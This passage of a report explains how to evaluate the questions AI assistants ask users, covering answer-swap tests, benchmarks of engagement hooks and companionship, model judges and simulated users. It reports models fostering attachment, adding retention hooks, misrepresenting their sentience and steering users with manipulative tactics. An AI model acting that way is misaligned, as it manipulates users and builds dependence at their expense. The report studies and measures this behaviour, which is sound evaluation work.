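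Each prompt also needs several wordings. *EUDAIMONIA* reworded messages without changing their meaning, and the verdict on whether a model's reply contained an engagement hook changed in 14 of 36 comparisons.

### Swapping the answer

Paired prompts show whether a model asks at the right time, but not whether it uses the answer. An answer-swap test checks whether it does. The tester lets the model ask its question, then makes two copies of the conversation and gives a different answer in each. In one copy the runner has never been injured, and in the other they hurt a knee in March. If the model suggests the same hill sprints in both, it ignored the answer.

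Language models rarely write the same reply twice, so the tester should also give the same answer several times to see how much the replies vary by chance. Replies to different answers must differ by more than this for the difference to count. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Beyond Small Talk*, which tested how a user's earlier disclosures affect a model's replies.

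The tester should compare the plans and ignore the pleasantries, because a model can write "Sorry to hear about your knee!" above an unchanged schedule. The change also has to make sense, since a harder plan would be dangerous for the injured runner.

The test catches questions that a model asks out of habit, but a question can pass without being needed. For example, a model might withhold a tip and ask whether the user wants it. That question passes because "yes" produces the tip and "no" doesn't, so the tester also has to compare both replies with the best one the model could have given without asking. A model can also overreact to an answer, for example by giving someone an easier running plan because they said a friend persuaded them to take up running.

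Rapport questions don't need to pass the test. A developer who removed every question that failed would lose many that people enjoy answering, such as "What was she like to run with?", which the assistant asked about a running partner who had died.

A fairer test of a rapport question is whether the next reply responds to what the user said. The tester could give the model two different answers, "She never stopped talking" and "She always waited for me at the top of the hill", and ask people to match each reply to the answer that produced it. People would be right half the time by guessing. If they can't do better, the model is writing replies that would fit any answer, like "That sounds lovely". Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the user wanted the question.

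### Tests for questions that users don't need

Other researchers have built tests for manipulative or companion-like behavior that partly concern questions. In the user-retention part of *DarkBench*, every prompt comes from someone looking for friendship or emotional support. One user asks the model to talk to them every day. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to, while Claude 3 Opus said it could not commit to that. Other language models judged whether each reply was an attempt to foster a sense of friendship. On average across 14 models, 77% of replies were.

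That figure doesn't measure how often models ask questions to drive engagement. A model can offer friendship without asking anything, and a user who has had a rough day and asks to chat might welcome the question "What went wrong?" The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, came closer to measuring questions. They identified 31 themes in Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as loneliness and naming the chatbot, and had language models write 368 messages on them. Each tested model replied once to each message, and another model, Qwen-3, rated the replies. One label, "retention, engagement", covers attempts to keep the user engaged beyond a direct answer or "immediate clarification needs", so clarifying questions are exempt but other follow-up questions can count.

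All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most strongly and Phi-4 least. For example, when a user told Gemma-3 that they loved talking to it, it thanked them warmly and asked whether anything was on their mind.

The retention label doesn't separate questions that build rapport from questions meant to keep the user engaged. One user writes, "Today was really hard. Can you just be with me for a moment?" Asking what happened is natural, but it could count as retention because it is neither a direct answer nor a clarification. Long replies were also more likely to receive any of the labels. Kaffee and colleagues don't report checking Qwen-3's ratings against human ratings.

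*EUDAIMONIA* tests current models on 969 opening messages. About a third are messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and the rest are such messages rewritten by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the replies of 26 models against nine requirements. Grok 4.7 failed the fewest checks (13.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (19.2%). Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%.

The requirement most relevant to questions forbids engagement hooks such as cliffhangers. Most of the others concern different things, such as flattery or claiming to have a body. Grok 4.7 also did best on engagement hooks, more than 50 percentage points ahead of the worst model. Claude Opus 4.6 violated this requirement in 36.3% of checks, and still did so in 34.1% when allowed to reason at length first.

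These rates are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to everyday use. The researchers checked for hooks only in responses to messages that had already drawn a hook from at least one model, so the test concentrates on messages that tend to provoke them.

The models also ran without a system prompt, as did those in the public test that failed to reproduce ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026. Developers should therefore test the finished app with its system prompt and memory switched on.

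### How far to trust a model judge

All these tests use language models as judges because people can't read thousands of replies after every update. The choice of judge can greatly change the result. The table shows how three judges scored the same user-retention replies in *DarkBench*. Agreement with people is given as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average of 14 models | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agreement with people |
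|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 87% | 12% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 93% | 42% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 97% | 41% | 0.66 |

All three judges gave Llama 3 70B the highest rate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge would lower the average by 28 points, even if the models being tested stayed the same.

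Newer judges still have trouble with hooks. When pairs of people labeled 20 replies for *EUDAIMONIA*, they agreed on 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 82.5% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5%, and GPT-5.4 57.5% (kappa 0.18). The overall ranking of models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini was the judge, but that ranking combines all nine requirements, so a developer who wants to measure hooks alone still needs a judge that can recognize them.

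Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes clarifying questions for web searches, simulates users' answers and rates both. Its panel has one strict, one typical and one lenient simulated annotator, but all three are GPT-4o with different instructions and settings. The panel and human annotators each compared the simulated answers with answers that people had written.

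| Which answer is better for... | People agree with each other | Panel agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 89% | 53% |
| Relevance | 86% | 73% |
| Usefulness | 73% | 68% |
| Overall quality | 79% | 75% |

The annotators simulated with GPT-4o agreed with one another most about naturalness, which is also where they agreed least with people. Their agreement with one another showed only that GPT-4o rates naturalness consistently.

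The panel did better at judging the questions. It agreed with the human annotators that, of five sets, a particular AI-written set was the most helpful and the human-written set was the least. But the panel's overall marks barely correlated with question complexity (0.08). It often gave second place to a set that averaged 24 words per question and required a college reading level, while the human-written questions averaged 10 words and a fifth-grade level. A panel like this could give high marks to a model whose questions are tiring to read.

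Developers should have people label a sample of replies for each behavior they want to measure, and publish how well the judge agrees with those labels on each one. A judge can have good average agreement and still be close to guessing about hooks.

### Simulated users who are too easy to question

Both testing and training on whole conversations usually rely on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people in customer service tasks. The AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became truly frustrated.

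Patient simulated users make questions seem less of a burden than they are, as they do in training. When simulated users volunteer information, the test can't show whether the model would have asked for it. For example, if a simulated runner immediately mentions a knee injury, the model has no need to ask about injuries. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and finds a large gap between their behavior. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step toward closing it.

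A simulated answer can look right and still be less useful than a real one. In experiments by Siro and colleagues, people rated simulated answers about as highly as human ones, but search engines usually found better results with the human answers, perhaps because people reused more words from their original search. A test based on simulated answers would have underestimated how much the questions helped.

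Newer simulated users are less cooperative. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in English and Chinese, trains its simulated user on messages from real people. A hidden "disclosure gate" sends the conversation down different branches depending on how the assistant behaves. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom even though they were the most immersive, which suggests that the test can distinguish real support from a warm manner.

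A tester can also make some simulated users skip questions, give vague answers, refuse to discuss their health, or leave the conversation. The tester can use records of real conversations to set how often each happens, then check whether the ranking of models changes when users become less patient.

### Questions that add up

A test of one reply can't detect a model that asks too much over time. Suppose an assistant ends each of 12 replies with a reasonable question about the user's feelings. Each reply might pass on its own, but the user would have to answer or ignore 12 personal questions. *HealthBench*, *DarkBench* and *INTIMA* all grade single replies, so they also can't show whether a model repeats a question or accepts a user's refusal to answer.

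The second part of *EUDAIMONIA* contains 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 violated at least one requirement in 39% of these, compared with in 32% of opening messages. Some increase is inevitable, because a model that makes a mistake in 5% of its replies will make at least one in 23% of five-reply conversations if the mistakes are independent.

For each user message, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's replies. That history contains none of the model's own earlier questions or the user's answers to them, so the test can't detect a model that repeatedly asks the same thing. Detecting this requires having the model write every reply in the conversation.

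A simple measure for such conversations is how many exchanges the user waits for an answer. In *Asking Forever* (2026), a judge checks after each turn whether the assistant has completely answered the original request. Some simulated users cooperate with the assistant's questions, and others press for a full answer. If two models write equally good running plans, the one that needs two exchanges is better than the one that needs nine. The judge doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so a tester has to measure quality separately.

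The ends of conversations need their own test cases. *NC-Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model recognizes that part of a conversation may be complete. A developer could add cases where the user says "thanks", "that's all" or "talk to you later" and count how often the model replies with another question.

What a user disclosed earlier can also change how a model replies to the same message. Kwok and colleagues had a language model play users whose messages ranged from small talk to painful confessions. Replies to equally personal messages differed depending on the conversation's history, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. The differences grew with the amount of deep disclosure and usually lasted for several turns after the user returned to lighter subjects.

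For several behaviors, the models differed from human supporters most consistently when users became less open. This matters for questions because a user who has changed the subject from their father's death to lunch may not want another question about their father. The researchers did not count questions separately, but a tester could use their method to count them.

*CoMPASS* (2026) simulates a user who becomes attached to the model in stages. The user first says that the conversations feel easy, later asks whether the two of them are friends, and finally comes close to declaring love. This tests whether a model encourages an attachment the user is already expressing. Another useful test would simulate a user who starts out neutral and simply answers whatever the model asks, to see how personal the conversation becomes.

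To ask well across repeated sessions, a model needs to remember earlier ones. A tester could have the same simulated user return every evening for two weeks and record how many personal questions the model asks, which ones the user has already answered, and whether the model returns on Thursday to a subject the user declined to discuss on Monday.

Records of real conversations can show patterns that a simulation would miss, but not their causes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The same analysis could include personal questions, but a long conversation after a question might only mean that the user already wanted to talk.

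### What a full evaluation would record

The table lists what a developer would need to record to judge a model's questions, and how much of the work a program could do.

| Record | How to measure it | Automatic or with people |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Compare how often the model asks in each half of the paired prompts | Automatic, once people have labeled the prompts |
| Relevance | Swap answers to clarifying questions, and match replies to answers for rapport questions | Mostly automatic, with samples for people to check |
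| Intrusiveness | Check whether a less personal question would have been enough, and ask users whether they minded | A model can flag sensitive subjects, but people have to say what bothers them |
| Number and timing | Count questions per reply, conversation and week, and note which come after a finished answer or a goodbye | Automatic |
| Respect for a refusal | Have users decline, then look for the same question in other words | Automatic, with samples for people to check |
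| Task outcome | Score the final result for everyone, including users who left | Automatic for code or facts, people for personal advice |
| Later checking | Plant a mistake in the advice and see whether users correct it | People |
| Well-being | Measure loneliness, dependence and time with other people over several weeks | People |

Even counting questions takes some care, because some sentences with question marks are lines in a story or items in a quiz. Borah and colleagues had a language model decide which sentences with question marks were questions to the user, and it agreed with people 87% of the time. A program also has to look separately for teasers worded as statements.

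The test of refusals should include more than one kind of request. If a runner says "I'd rather not talk about my health", the model should write a cautious training plan and say when to see a doctor. It fails if it asks again ("Any injuries at all?") or withholds the plan. If a user wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen but won't answer a health question, their answer could prevent serious harm, so the model could explain once why it asked and suggest a pharmacist if they still decline.

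Participants in the human study by Borah and colleagues preferred direct answers, but they more often said that a thought-provoking question would make them keep thinking about the subject. A test should therefore record both preferences and continued interest, because preferences alone would miss that benefit and continued interest alone would favor teasers.

In a trial described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them toward. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%, but recognizing the tactics was a separate outcome from resisting them. Trials of a model's questions should therefore observe whether users check the advice, as Zheng and colleagues did with planted faults, as well as ask whether they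 trust it.

The well-being trial would take the longest. A developer could randomly assign users of the same assistant to receive no rapport questions, an occasional one, or one in every reply, and keep everything else the same. The month-long trials so far have not made this comparison. The developer should get users' consent and include those who stop using the assistant in the analysis.

Such a trial has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 1,570 people in each group. To detect a difference of 0.06, the size that Kirk and colleagues found between personal and political conversations, it needs about 4,400 in each. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would reduce these numbers. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many people, but few outside researchers could.

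The automatic tests cost little, so developers can run them before every release. Trials with people make more sense when a developer changes how often the model asks or what it remembers. Developers should keep the results separate, because a single average could hide that a model wrote better running plans but pressed users about their health after they had refused to discuss it.
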